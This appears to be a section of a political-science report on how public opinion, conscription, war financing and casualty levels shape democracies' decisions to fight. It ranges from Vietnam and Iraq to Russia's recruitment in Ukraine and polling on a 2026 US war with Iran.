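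Lebanon shows how this can work. In October 1983 Congress authorised President Reagan to keep marines there for another 18 months, and less than two weeks later a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. By February House Democrats were preparing a resolution that called for withdrawal, and Reagan announced that the marines would leave, with more than a year of the authorisation left. No law required him to withdraw them, and he faced an election that November. But the Lebanese army was also falling apart that week, which might have been enough to make him withdraw.

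An opposition majority could also make a war longer. *Forever wars*, a study of interventions on the side of governments fighting civil wars, points out that opponents in the legislature can use a withdrawal as proof that the leader has failed. A president who expects that attack may prefer to leave the decision to his successor. Kriner's result suggests that the pressure to withdraw is usually stronger than the pressure to stay, at least in the United States, but the two probably cancel out in some wars.

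### Bargaining among insiders

Elizabeth Saunders thinks that all of this overstates the public's influence. She argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that presidents answer mainly to elites, meaning legislators, military leaders and senior advisers. They follow the war closely and can damage the president by going public with what they know, while most voters pay little attention until elites start to quarrel. The president therefore bargains with the elites, for example by giving the generals some of the troops they ask for or appointing a well-known hawk to the cabinet. If he keeps enough of them on his side, he can fight a war that most voters oppose. He may also leave one that voters still support.

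Her argument explains well why the Iraq war continued in 2007. The public had turned against the war and voters had punished Bush's party, but enough Republicans in Congress stayed with him to block a withdrawal.

Saunders seems to disagree with Koch and Sullivan about left-wing leaders. In her account, Democratic presidents are under pressure to prove that they aren't weak, so they placate hawks and can end up stuck in wars they never much believed in. President Obama kept Bush's defence secretary and sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan in December 2009, promising to start bringing them home after 18 months. Koch and Sullivan would expect a Democrat to withdraw as his approval falls. Both accounts could be right if left-wing leaders escalate to satisfy insiders and then withdraw when their own voters lose patience, but 15 failed interventions in three countries are too few to settle the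 question.

Elites aren't independent of the public either. Legislators want to be re-elected, and the 2006 results show that war deaths in their own states and districts can lose them votes. Saunders explains persuasively why a president can ignore a bad poll for months or years, but her argument is less persuasive if it means that voters hardly matter, since insiders desert a president partly because they fear those voters.

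### Wars ended early, held back or never started

Public opinion might end a war early, make a government fight with restraint, or stop a war from starting. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, since a government can fight a long war with restraint, as Johnson did in Vietnam.

The best evidence is on wars that end early, because researchers can see when each war began and ended and who was in power. Even there, falling support shortens only some wars, mainly those of left-wing governments and those in which a new party takes over, and may prolong others.

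The evidence for restraint comes mostly from individual decisions. Johnson and Nixon largely avoided sending the National Guard and reserves to Vietnam, apparently because they feared the political consequences. Bush did send them to Iraq, and Karol and Miguel found that he lost no measurable votes by calling them up, beyond those he lost through casualties. Johnson and Nixon may have overestimated the danger, though Vietnam was a much bloodier war and the reaction might have been worse. Even a mistaken fear would have restrained them, because leaders act on what they expect voters to do. Other limits on the war had different causes. Johnson kept ground troops out of North Vietnam largely because he feared that China would intervene.

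Evidence is scarcest for wars that never started. According to Koch and Sullivan's review, studies have reached conflicting results on whether unpopular presidents use force less often. Some find no relationship, some find that presidents use force more when their approval is falling, and others find that they use it more when approval is high. The election calendar is a better test, because in many countries the date of the next election doesn't depend on what an enemy is doing. Karol and Miguel cite a 1991 study by the political scientist Kurt Gaubatz, which found that democracies are significantly less likely to start conflicts in election years. This is good evidence that leaders fear voters, but it doesn't show that the fear prevents wars, since a leader can wait until the election is over.

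## How have governments already kept the human cost of war away from voters?

A leader who fears that voters will turn on him over a war can put it off, abandon it, or fight it with fewer of their relatives. States did the last of these long before they had drones. Before the Second World War, according to Dissent's *Democracy and the Conscript*, they fought their colonial wars with volunteers and mercenaries, many of them recruited abroad. The Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas still did much of the fighting in Indochina and Malaya after 1945. France departed from this practice when it sent drafted citizens to Algeria, as did the United States when it sent them to Vietnam.

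### Sending somebody else

Governments with a draft can still choose whose sons it takes. Atkinson et al. compared American counties during the Vietnam War, when local boards decided who would serve, and found that deaths were 32 percent higher in counties without close elections than in counties with them. After a lottery replaced this system in late 1969, the gap closed. American strategy also changed, and casualties fell sharply. Atkinson et al. argue that the government had been protecting the voters it most needed, and that once it could no longer do so it had to protect everyone. But Nixon was already withdrawing troops, so the lottery can't explain all of the fall in casualties.

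The United States ended the draft in 1973. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found in *Determinants of Military Conscription* that democracies are less likely than other states to conscript, and that states at war or in a lasting rivalry are more likely to.

France sent conscripts to Algeria but kept most of them out of the worst fighting. According to Caverley, locally recruited soldiers made up 90 percent of the units that controlled the countryside, a small and largely professional force did most of the attacking, and exemptions spared much of the middle class. Between 1955 and 1957 the number of French troops grew by a factor of 2.5, while annual spending on the war rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion, so spending per soldier roughly tripled. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it their own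 family's most important problem. This weakens Mack's view that the burden on the French themselves was the main source of opposition.

The United States also kept some of the human cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq away from its voters by relying on allies and contractors. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars following the September 2001 attacks had killed about 7,000 American service members and about 8,000 contractors working for the United States. More than 65,000 Afghan soldiers and police had also died. Many of the contractors were foreigners, and their deaths rarely made local news in the United States.

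Better medicine lowers the number of deaths without changing who fights. At Goldberg's survival rate for Iraq, the 3,400 hostile deaths there imply that about 34,700 soldiers were hit. At his rate for Vietnam, about 4,700 of them would have died. The roughly 1,300 additional survivors came home wounded, some of them badly, but newspapers' death totals did not include them.

### Do democracies lose fewer soldiers?

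Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, compared deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer people. They attribute this to pressure from voters, which gives leaders a reason to build stronger forces, find powerful allies, choose less costly strategies and fight far from home. Rich and powerful states can also do some of this whoever governs them.

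Democracies might lose fewer soldiers because they avoid bloody wars, or because they fight the same wars with better-equipped soldiers. To separate these explanations, the economist Pavel Yakovlev used average battle deaths for 64 countries and measured equipment by military spending per soldier (*Saving lives in armed conflicts*, 2008). More democratic countries spent more per soldier, and a 10 percent rise in that spending was associated with about 9 percent fewer deaths. After he accounted for spending, democracy had no significant effect of its own. He estimated that avoiding one death cost an extra $4.5 million to $7.3 million.

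With only 64 averages, a real direct effect could easily go undetected. Spending per soldier also partly reflects national wealth, and in Yakovlev's results economic freedom affected it almost five times as much as democracy did. Still, the estimate suggests that democracies save lives mainly by spending more per soldier, and that other rich governments could do the same.

Governments spend some of this money on mechanisation, the replacement of foot soldiers with armoured vehicles. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders 2010) investigated what determined how far states mechanised between 1979 and 2001. Fear of casualties is only one possible reason. A government may also buy tanks because it can afford them, because its neighbour has them, or because its borders run across open plains. Caverley found that democracies facing a strategic threat spend a larger share of their defence budget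 on equipment, which suggests that threats matter but that democracies respond to them by relying more on machines.

Researchers disagree about whether ending conscription saves lives. Vasquez (2005), in *Shouldering the Soldiering*, argued that democracies with conscript armies suffer fewer combat casualties than those with professional ones. His dissertation, *International Politics by Ordinary Means*, argues that leaders with more conscripts in uniform feel more pressure to keep losses down, so they end disputes before many soldiers die. A professional army draws on fewer families with influence, so a leader can risk it more freely.

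Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) found that in wars between states, volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript ones, and volunteer armies of democracies suffered the fewest. They compare conscription to the seizure of property, which encourages waste because the state doesn't pay the full price of what it takes. By this reasoning, a general who can replace dead soldiers with draftees has less reason to buy armour for them.

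Vasquez studied militarised disputes, most of which end in threats or skirmishes, while Horowitz and colleagues studied wars. Both findings could be right if conscription makes leaders quicker to settle disputes but careless with lives once a full war has begun. In that case, a government that ends the draft would lose fewer soldiers in each war but may be more willing to enter the next one.

### What a draft does to support for war

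In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) used a survey experiment and found strong evidence that conscription lowers Americans' support for military action. They attribute this to self-interest, since people are less keen on a war that they or their families might have to fight. They said the result held up in several different settings (quoted in The National Interest's *News Flash*, 2011).

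Kriner and Shen found that the draft's effect on support for war depends on party. In their experiment, reported in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, respondents considered a mission to defend South Korea. Bringing back the draft significantly lowered support among Democrats but not among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was smaller if respondents learned that a draft would spread the sacrifice more equally, which would not matter to a purely selfish voter. The experiment took place in February 2011, according to Peace Science Digest, when the United States had been at war for nine years without a draft, so most respondents had never lived with one.

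Members of Congress also seem to react when war puts their own families at risk. *No Kin in the Game*, a study reported by The Intercept (2017), examined 249 votes related to conscription by 3,963 legislators during the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Legislators with draft-age sons were 10 to 17 percent less likely to vote hawkishly than those with only daughters of that age. Whether a legislator has a son or a daughter is close to chance, so this is unusually good evidence that personal risk changes decisions. The votes were about the draft, though, and a father can support a war and still vote to keep his son out of it.

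If drafts lower support for war, states with drafts should start fewer conflicts. Margulies points out in *Drafting restraint* that there is little evidence they do. One study that Yakovlev cites found that they get into more disputes. Margulies attributes these results to earlier tests that treated all conscription alike, as if any draft would restrain a government. A draft that takes a few poor men for a year does not threaten the people a leader depends on.

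The economist Patrick Warren offers a different explanation in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, which models citizens who differ in how much they would gain from a war and how much they would lose by serving. In his model, a government fights more often with a pure draft than with volunteers if it needs only weak support to go to war, and less often if it needs strong support.

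An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a war is worth 5 to each of 100 citizens, and a draft would be a burden of 2 to 40 of them and 10 to the other 60, who dread serving. Then 40 support the war. With a volunteer army, everyone pays the same tax instead. If the tax is 4, all 100 support the war, and if it is 6, nobody does. A government that needs 30 supporters can always fight with a draft, but can fight with volunteers only if the tax is below 5. A government that needs 60 can fight only with volunteers, and only if the tax is below 5. On this model, ending the draft removes a restraint on war mainly in states where leaders need broad consent, which are mostly democracies.

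### When the average voter gets a war cheaply

Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist, accepts Kant's logic that citizens will hesitate to fight a war if they bear its burdens, but he thinks democracies can become too willing to fight when most citizens bear very little. Armies that rely on machines need few recruits and lose few of them, so the main burden is financial, and in an unequal country the rich pay most of the taxes. He calls the result a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss.

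He builds on the median voter theorem, which holds that under majority rule the policy preferred by the middle voter wins. Suppose five voters earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $350,000, and a 10 percent income tax would pay for a $50,000 war. Each voter values the war at $5,000, so it is worth $25,000 to the group, half of what it costs. But the three poorest would pay only $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 in tax, so they would vote for the war and outvote the other two. If the war also required a draft, and each voter minded the risk as much as losing $4,000, all five would vote against it.

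Replacing soldiers with machines therefore changes both the material cost M and the deaths D in the inequality p × V > M + w × D. The war with an aim worth 100, a material cost of 20 and 5,000 expected deaths, each weighted at 0.01, needed a 70 percent chance of success. If machines cut the deaths to 1,000 and raise the material cost to 50, the war is worth fighting for the country as a whole at a 60 percent chance. But the middle voter in the example pays 40 percent of the average tax bill and so weighs the material cost as 20, which makes a 30 percent chance enough. A leader who follows that voter will enter more wars and lose more of them.

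Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, expects such a democracy to fight badly as well as often. He argues that voters who don't want to send soldiers get an army that relies on firepower, which is poorly suited to fighting insurgents. The 2007 surge in Iraq was supposed to protect the population with more soldiers on the ground, but while coalition personnel increased by 28 percent, the number of bombs and missiles dropped from aircraft increased by 746 percent. By his count, democracies win 62 percent of wars between states but only 47 percent of their campaigns against insurgents abroad, compared with 40 and 58 percent for other governments. Lyall compared similar wars and found that democracies did no worse against insurgents, but Caverley replies that democracy may itself lead governments to choose these wars and to fight them with machines.

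In a debate about his book (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*), his evidence on public opinion included surveys in 37 democracies, where people with lower incomes were more supportive of higher military spending. Poorer Americans and Israelis were also more inclined to support the use of force. Democracies with highly capitalised armies were more likely to try to change the international status quo by force, but he did not find this among non-democracies.

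Income is correlated with education, religion and party, however, and any of these might explain why poorer people favour military spending. David Lake's objection is more basic. The theory that the middle voter makes the rich pay has done poorly in studies of ordinary taxes and welfare, where payroll and consumption taxes fall on everyone and the rich have influence beyond their votes, and he sees no reason it should work better for defence. He also suspects that autocrats shift the costs of war onto others even more, because they can tax or draft the poor and keep the gains.

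Elizabeth Saunders distinguishes two versions of Caverley's argument. In the strong version, voters who bear little of the cost of war push their leaders towards it. In the weak version, they stop paying attention and let their leaders decide. Saunders finds the weak version more plausible because it fits her view that voters mostly follow elites. Caverley himself accepts that voters rarely start wars. The weak version still removes a restraint on leaders, but it predicts only that democracies' behaviour will depend more on who is in charge, not that they will be more aggressive than other states.

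Some of Caverley's own polling evidence also suggests that voters care about more than their own burden. In 1967, 44 percent of Americans said the Vietnam War had affected their personal lives, and more of them mentioned inflation than casualties. But when the same poll asked what troubled people about the war, 31 percent named casualties or killing and only 7 percent named rising costs. Many people objected to the deaths even though they had lost no one themselves. A government might remove that objection by bringing deaths close to zero, as some air campaigns have, but not by exempting the middle class from the draft or hiring professional soldiers.

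### Borrowing the money

Governments can also hide the financial cost of war by borrowing. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that a war tax makes voters ask every year whether the war is worth it, and that borrowing lets a government avoid the question. The United States paid for much of the Korean War with higher taxes. It borrowed to pay for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and cut taxes in 2001 and again in 2003, the year it invaded Iraq. In survey experiments by Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías, Americans supported a war less if it would be funded by a tax rather than by debt.

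According to War on the Rocks' *Just Put it On Our Tab*, President Johnson resisted his economic advisers' calls for a tax to fund the Vietnam War because he feared that Congress would cut his social programmes and look more closely at the war. Much of the money came from contingency funds, and officials could not tell which spending was for Vietnam. Johnson accepted an income tax surcharge in 1968, after the war had become unpopular.

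Caverley argues that voters shift the cost of war to the rich, and Kreps adds that they also shift it to the future. According to Law & Liberty's *Let's Get Real about War*, the combined effect is that military families bear the deaths and the next generation bears the debt. But borrowing doesn't hide the cost completely. The inflation that Americans complained about in 1967 came partly from not taxing them for the war. It is also uncertain how much would have changed if voters had seen the cost, because so few people named it as what troubled them. That may mean that voters care little about money, or that Johnson had hidden the cost well.

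### Buying soldiers in Russia

Russia's war in Ukraine shows that a government with little to fear from elections may still avoid drafting its citizens. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including as many as 325,000 dead. The BBC and the Russian news site Mediazona had by then confirmed almost 160,000 deaths by name, using obituaries, cemeteries and official records. The BBC's experts believed that such a list included 45 to 65 percent of all deaths, which implies roughly 245,000 to 355,000 dead. By comparison, the Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan before it withdrew.

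The Russian state has hidden its military death toll in Ukraine. It last announced a total, of 5,937 deaths, in September 2022. On the same day President Putin ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 reservists. Police arrested more than 1,300 protesters within hours, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 47 percent of Russians felt anxiety, fear or horror at the news, and that Putin's approval had fallen from 83 to 77 percent in a month. The fall was small, and people in a police state may not answer honestly, but his ratings had barely changed in response to the deaths of the previous six months. By early 2023 they had recovered.

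Putin did not order a second mobilisation in the next three years, and the state offered recruits money instead. In the summer of 2024 it doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, and Moscow's city government raised the total for its recruits to 1.9 million, almost two years of the average Russian wage. Families of the dead received at least 5 million. Officials claimed that more than 400,000 people a year signed contracts in 2024 and 2025, many of them from poor regions where they could not otherwise have earned such sums.

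The state also turned to people whose deaths would cause little protest. The Wagner Group, a private military company, recruited at least 48,000 prisoners by promising them a pardon after six months. According to documents that the BBC and Mediazona obtained, about 17,000 of them died in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The army later took over prison recruitment, and it has also enlisted men from Central Asia, Nepal and Cuba. In late 2024, North Korea sent about 11,000 soldiers to help drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region.

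Putin may have had reasons besides fear of the public to avoid another call-up. Russia was short of workers, and the army had struggled to train and equip the men it mobilised in 2022. But labour shortages do not easily explain why Russians protested and fled when the state might take anyone, yet stayed mostly quiet while far larger numbers of volunteers, prisoners and foreigners died. At least where the press is censored, sensitivity to casualties seems to depend less on the number of deaths than on whether people think they or their sons could be next.

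## What happened to public support in wars that cost few friendly lives?

If voters mainly fear for themselves and their relatives, a war in which almost nobody on the stronger side dies should keep its support, or at least provoke little opposition. The United States has fought several such wars, mostly from the air, and they are the closest real test of how war fought by autonomous forces would affect public opinion. The test is imperfect because an enemy can still shoot down pilots, and an air war depends on crewed bases, ships and tanker aircraft. Governments also tend to fight this way when they think the aim isn't worth an invasion, so the public may have cared little about these wars from the start.

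### Kosovo and Libya

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army and police out of Kosovo, where they were driving out the Albanian majority. The alliance lost nobody in combat, though two American helicopter pilots died in a training accident in Albania. President Clinton said on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and for much of the campaign pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet, beyond the reach of most Yugoslav air defences.

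In Gallup's polls, American support for NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia was about 50 percent when it began, rose to about 60 percent in mid-April and fell back to about 50 percent by late May. Friendly deaths can't explain the fall. By late May NATO had hit a column of refugees and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Yugoslavia had not yielded. Yugoslavia gave in early in June, so nobody knows how far support would have dropped if the bombing had gone on longer.

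Congress was as divided as the public. On 28 April the House voted 249–180 against paying for ground troops without its approval and 290–139 against ordering a withdrawal, and tied 213–213 on a resolution supporting the air campaign. Within a month it had voted to fund the bombing. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has authorised them to stay. Clinton continued the bombing past that limit, and his Justice Department later argued that this funding counted as authorisation.

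President Obama went further in 2011. The United States and its allies bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya from 19 March to the end of October, and no American died in the fighting. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May, Obama neither stopped the campaign nor asked Congress to authorise it. In June his administration told Congress that the American part of the campaign did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave senators four reasons: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. American aircraft and drones were still striking targets, but Libyan forces had little ability to hit back.

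This is a weak reading of the law, since the House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict". But no court ruled on Koh's argument, and Congress never passed a measure rejecting it. If a later government adopted it, a small campaign fought entirely by machines could last for years without triggering the 60-day limit, because no American soldier would be in danger. Koh's other conditions would still prevent a large campaign from being exempt, at least in theory.

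The lack of American deaths did not make the Libyan war popular. In Gallup's first poll 47 percent approved, less than for other recent American campaigns at the same stage, and by June 39 percent approved and 46 percent disapproved. On 24 June the House voted 295–123 against authorising the war, then 238–180 against cutting off most of its funding. Members could disown the war without ending it, and few voters were demanding its end. The following year an attack on the American mission in Benghazi killed four Americans, including the ambassador, and congressional committees investigated it for years. Much of that was election politics, but the seven-month war had not given the president's opponents a comparable issue to use against him.

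### Drones in Pakistan and a raid on Caracas

The long drone campaigns were more popular than either air war. The CIA carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and the United States also used drones in Yemen and Somalia. The aircraft carried no crew, though in 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven CIA employees and contractors at an Afghan base that supported the strikes. In a Washington Post–ABC poll of February 2012, 83 percent of Americans approved of using drones against terrorist suspects abroad. In Pew Research Center polls, 56 percent approved of missile strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan in 2013, and 58 percent did in 2015. About half of the 2015 respondents were very concerned that the strikes endangered civilians, so some people must have approved despite that concern. In July 2010 the House rejected by 372–38 a resolution to withdraw American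 forces from Pakistan. Successive presidents relied on the authorisation that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks.

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The raid took a few hours, and no American soldier died. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll over the next two days, about a third of Americans approved, a similar share disapproved, and the rest were unsure. About two-thirds of Republicans approved, compared with about one in ten Democrats. The Senate voted to take up a resolution against further action in Venezuela, with five Republicans voting in favour. President Trump denounced the five, two of them changed their minds, and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to block the measure.

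Friendly deaths were at or near zero in all these cases, but approval ranged from about a third to more than four-fifths, so something else must explain the differences. The drone campaigns had an aim that almost everyone shared after 2001, and presidents from both parties ran them. The Venezuela raid was a quick and complete military success, but Democrats still rejected it. That fits poorly with the view that voters reward success, although a poll taken within two days measures first impressions.

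### The Iran war of 2026

The war with Iran was far larger than any of these. It began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 other Iranian leaders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases across the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. Trump had estimated the war would last four to five weeks. He agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, imposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports six days later, and signed an interim agreement with Iran on 17 June. Iran soon attacked ships in the strait, the United States retaliated, and by 8 July the ceasefire had collapsed.

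At the end of October, the Pentagon counted 23 American deaths in the Iran war. Enemy fire caused 11, and the other 12 were non-hostile, including six airmen who died when a refuelling tanker crashed in Iraq in March (Frank 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). Enemy fire had wounded another 865, or about 79 for each hostile death, compared with about nine in the Iraq war on Goldberg's figures. Many of the Iran injuries were probably concussions from missile blasts, which are counted the same way as a lost leg.

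The Pentagon keeps these casualties in two lists. In July it moved four deaths from the Iran war total to a category called "Overseas Operations", according to CBS News' *Pentagon lists 4 killed in Iran war under "Overseas Operations Casualties"* (2026). In November Trump claimed that the US had not lost a soldier in five months, but Hindustan Times' *Trump claims US hasn't 'lost a soldier in five months'* (2026) points out that an attack on an air base in Jordan had killed three in July. Evidently, a leader can think even so small a total is worth disputing.

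By 13 November the war had cost $48.3 billion in operations, munitions and replacement equipment, according to Business Standard's *Iran war costs surpass $48.3 billion; Pentagon yet to assess base damage*. The blockade adds about $32.5 million a day. The total excludes damage to American bases, which Pentagon sources put at $5 billion to $15 billion, as Shelton notes in *US-Iran War Cost Crosses $48 Billion*.

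The $48.3 billion comes to about $140 for each person in the United States, which few would have noticed, but they did notice the price of petrol. It rose from $3.00 a gallon a year earlier to $4.17 in early November, before falling to $3.50 by 2 December. A household that burned 20 gallons a week paid about $100 a month more at $4.17 than at $3.00. In Caverley's theory, the middle voter tolerates expensive wars because the rich pay for them. An oil shock, however, costs poorer people more relative to their income, because they spend a larger share of it on fuel.

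### What Americans objected to

The polls below are in order of date. The March and April figures come from *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a University of Maryland review of polling in the war's first two months. The July figures come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, and from AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). The November figures come from RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026).

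| Date | Pollster | Question | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb–1 March | Reuters/Ipsos | Approve of the strikes | 27 | 43 |
| 16–22 March | Pew | Right decision to use force | 38 | 59 |
| 24–28 April | Washington Post–ABC–Ipsos | Right to use force, or a mistake | 36 | 61 |
| 10–21 July | Chicago Council | Worth the costs | 31 | 68 |
| 30 July (published) | AP-NORC | Worth fighting | 33 | 64 |
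| 4–12 Nov | Reagan Institute | Approve of "military actions" | 45 | 50 |
| 6–9 Nov | Reuters/Ipsos | Approve of Trump's handling of Iran | 26 | 62 |
| 20–23 Nov | Economist/YouGov | Right decision to go to war | 25 | 57 |

KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reports that the first of these polls closed before the military announced any American deaths. So deaths can't explain why the war started out unpopular. They also explain little of what followed. Mueller's equations for Korea and Vietnam, applied to 888 dead and wounded, predict support of 71 and 75 percent.

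Question wording accounts for some of the variation. Support in Reuters/Ipsos polls rose ten points to 37 percent by mid-March, but this may not be a rally effect, because the first poll offered "unsure" as an answer, which 29 percent chose, while the later one made people choose a side. The November poll for the Reagan Institute, a conservative foundation that promotes a strong military, asked about "military actions" and did not mention Trump. In June the same institute had recorded 54 percent approval, while only one in four Reuters/Ipsos respondents that month said the war had been worth its costs. The level of support is therefore uncertain, but no poll in the review found a majority for the war in its first two months.

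In early March, early in the war, 59 percent of registered voters told Quinnipiac University that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and 62 percent said that the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. By late July, 69 percent of respondents, including four in ten Republicans, said that Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals, according to Aaj TV's *Just one in three Americans back Iran war, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). Trump had offered several goals, among them helping Iranians overthrow their rulers, destroying Iran's missiles, and keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon, and because the goals kept changing, it was hard to judge whether the war was succeeding.

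The public also doubted that the war was going well. Within ten days, 71 percent expected it to last months or longer. In a YouGov poll on 17 March, 45 percent thought it was going badly and 28 percent thought it was going well. By the end of April, 61 percent told Marist pollsters that it had done more harm than good. The success thesis would predict these doubts, though people who disliked the war for other reasons would also have called it a failure.

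Fuel prices mattered more over time. In March, 55 percent said that higher petrol prices had hurt their household's finances, and by May 63 percent did. In a YouGov poll taken before the midterm elections, 56 percent said the government should put avoiding price rises ahead of the war's goals, and 22 percent said the reverse (UA.News, *44% of Americans less likely to support candidates backing war with Iran*, 2026). The Institute for Global Affairs, part of the consultancy Eurasia Group, commissioned the poll. Ramsay and Gallagher warn against treating prices as the whole explanation, and the timing supports them, since most people already opposed the war before it had cost them much. But two-thirds of respondents in late March expected petrol prices to rise, so some of the early opposition may have been to price rises people expected.

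Harm to Iranians troubled people less consistently. Forty-eight percent thought the killing of Iran's leaders was justified, and 43 percent thought it wasn't. But 75 percent reacted badly when Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran came to terms, which must include many of his own voters. A threat that plain seems to have provoked the moral objection that Merom describes.

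Pollsters asked little about American deaths, and none of the questions in Ramsay and Gallagher's review is about them. The clearest evidence is from the first weekend, when 42 percent of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos they would be less likely to support the campaign if American troops were killed or injured. Republican support held up much better than those answers suggested. In November, after 23 deaths, 72 percent of Republicans still approved in the Reagan Institute poll. Trump's overall approval started to slip again in late July, after strikes that killed several Americans, according to Ramsay and Gallagher. But a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week showed it rising three points, to 37 percent.

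Even so, casualty aversion is clear in what the public would support next. In the Reagan Institute poll, 55 percent supported expanding air and naval attacks without ground troops, including a third of those who disapproved of the war so far. Support fell to 45 percent for sending a limited number of troops against nuclear sites, and to 34 percent for sending a large ground force. Ground war also differs from bombing because it usually means occupying a country and staying there. But a president reading these results would conclude that he had much more freedom to use aircraft than soldiers.

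### How much was party loyalty?

Partisanship is the strongest rival explanation for the war's unpopularity. *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz 2026) reports a Chicago Council survey in which 63 percent of Republicans said the war had been worth the costs, while 91 percent of Democrats said it had not. Trump's approval was 41 percent when the war began. If almost everyone who disliked him would have rejected any war he started, support could hardly have risen much above 45 percent, however few Americans died and however well the war went. The Venezuela raid is further evidence for this explanation.

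Partisanship probably explains most of the missing rally effect. President George W. Bush's approval rose 39 points after the attacks of September 2001, when Democratic leaders stood behind him, and about 70 percent of Americans supported the Iraq war in its early months. Partisanship also makes comparisons with older wars misleading. Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026) reports that net approval of the decision to attack Iran fell to minus 30 in under six months, while Vietnam took six years. But Americans in 1965 were much less inclined to judge a war by the president's party, so part of that difference comes from a change in voters.

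Party loyalty doesn't explain everything, though. Independents said the war had not been worth it by about three to one. Among Republicans, 77 percent of those in Trump's Make America Great Again movement called it worthwhile, but only 41 percent of the rest did. In November 51 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict. Democratic politicians weren't leading these people either. They concentrated on demanding a vote in Congress and offered no plan of their own for Iran, and in April slightly fewer voters trusted them to handle it than trusted the Republicans. Berinsky's theory that people follow politicians they trust fits committed partisans better than independents, who had no obvious politician to follow.

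Trump also made no public case for war before he attacked, so doubters never heard an argument they might have accepted. At the start, only 27 percent thought the United States had made enough effort at diplomacy. That objection would have applied even if there had been no friendly deaths.

### Congress, the election and the blockade

Since February Democrats have forced more than a dozen war-powers votes, most of which have failed. In early June the House narrowly passed a resolution directing Trump to end military action against Iran, and the Senate passed it 50–48 on 23 June, with four Republicans in favour and two absent. It was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, to take American forces out of a war. Trump had vetoed the joint resolutions Congress passed against involvement in Yemen's war in 2019 and against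 war with Iran in 2020.

Trump ignored the resolution to halt the Iran war. As Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, the White House calls the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional, and a 1983 Supreme Court ruling suggests that such a measure has no legal force unless the president can veto it. Officials added that there was nothing to end because hostilities had stopped with the April ceasefire, although the navy was still blockading Iran's ports. Two weeks later both sides were bombing again. Obama's lawyers had made a different argument, that bombing without much risk to Americans did not count as hostilities.

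The resolutions that followed fell just short:

- On 23 July the House passed a second one, and the Senate rejected a similar measure.
- On 24 September the Senate rejected a House-passed resolution by 49–50. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, notes that Vance could have broken a tie, as he had over Venezuela.
- On 19 November the Senate rejected by 48–51 a resolution that the House had passed by 220–204.

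The Republicans lost both houses of Congress between the last two votes. "The reason we lost is the war," Vance wrote the next day, according to JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026). Trump called the post accurate and said he would do it all again. Petrol prices probably hurt the party more than the war, though by then voters could hardly separate the two. Losing the election did not make Republican senators more willing to stop the war. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and had voted for the September resolution, voted against the November one, calling it "just a statement from Congress".

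At the start of December, the war was nine months old and the blockade continued. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement with Iran and would be "okay" if Congress refused to pay for the war, CBS News reports in *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. He had put off a decision on new air strikes until after 1 January. Democrats take control of Congress that month, and Murray says in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that they are considering using the budget to stop him.

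Earlier research gives several reasons why Trump could carry on with the war, none of which depends on how few Americans had died. Koch and Sullivan found that right-wing leaders tend to keep fighting as their approval falls, and Croco found that leaders who started a war have the most to lose by giving it up. Trump also cannot run again, so the voters who punished his party could not vote him out.

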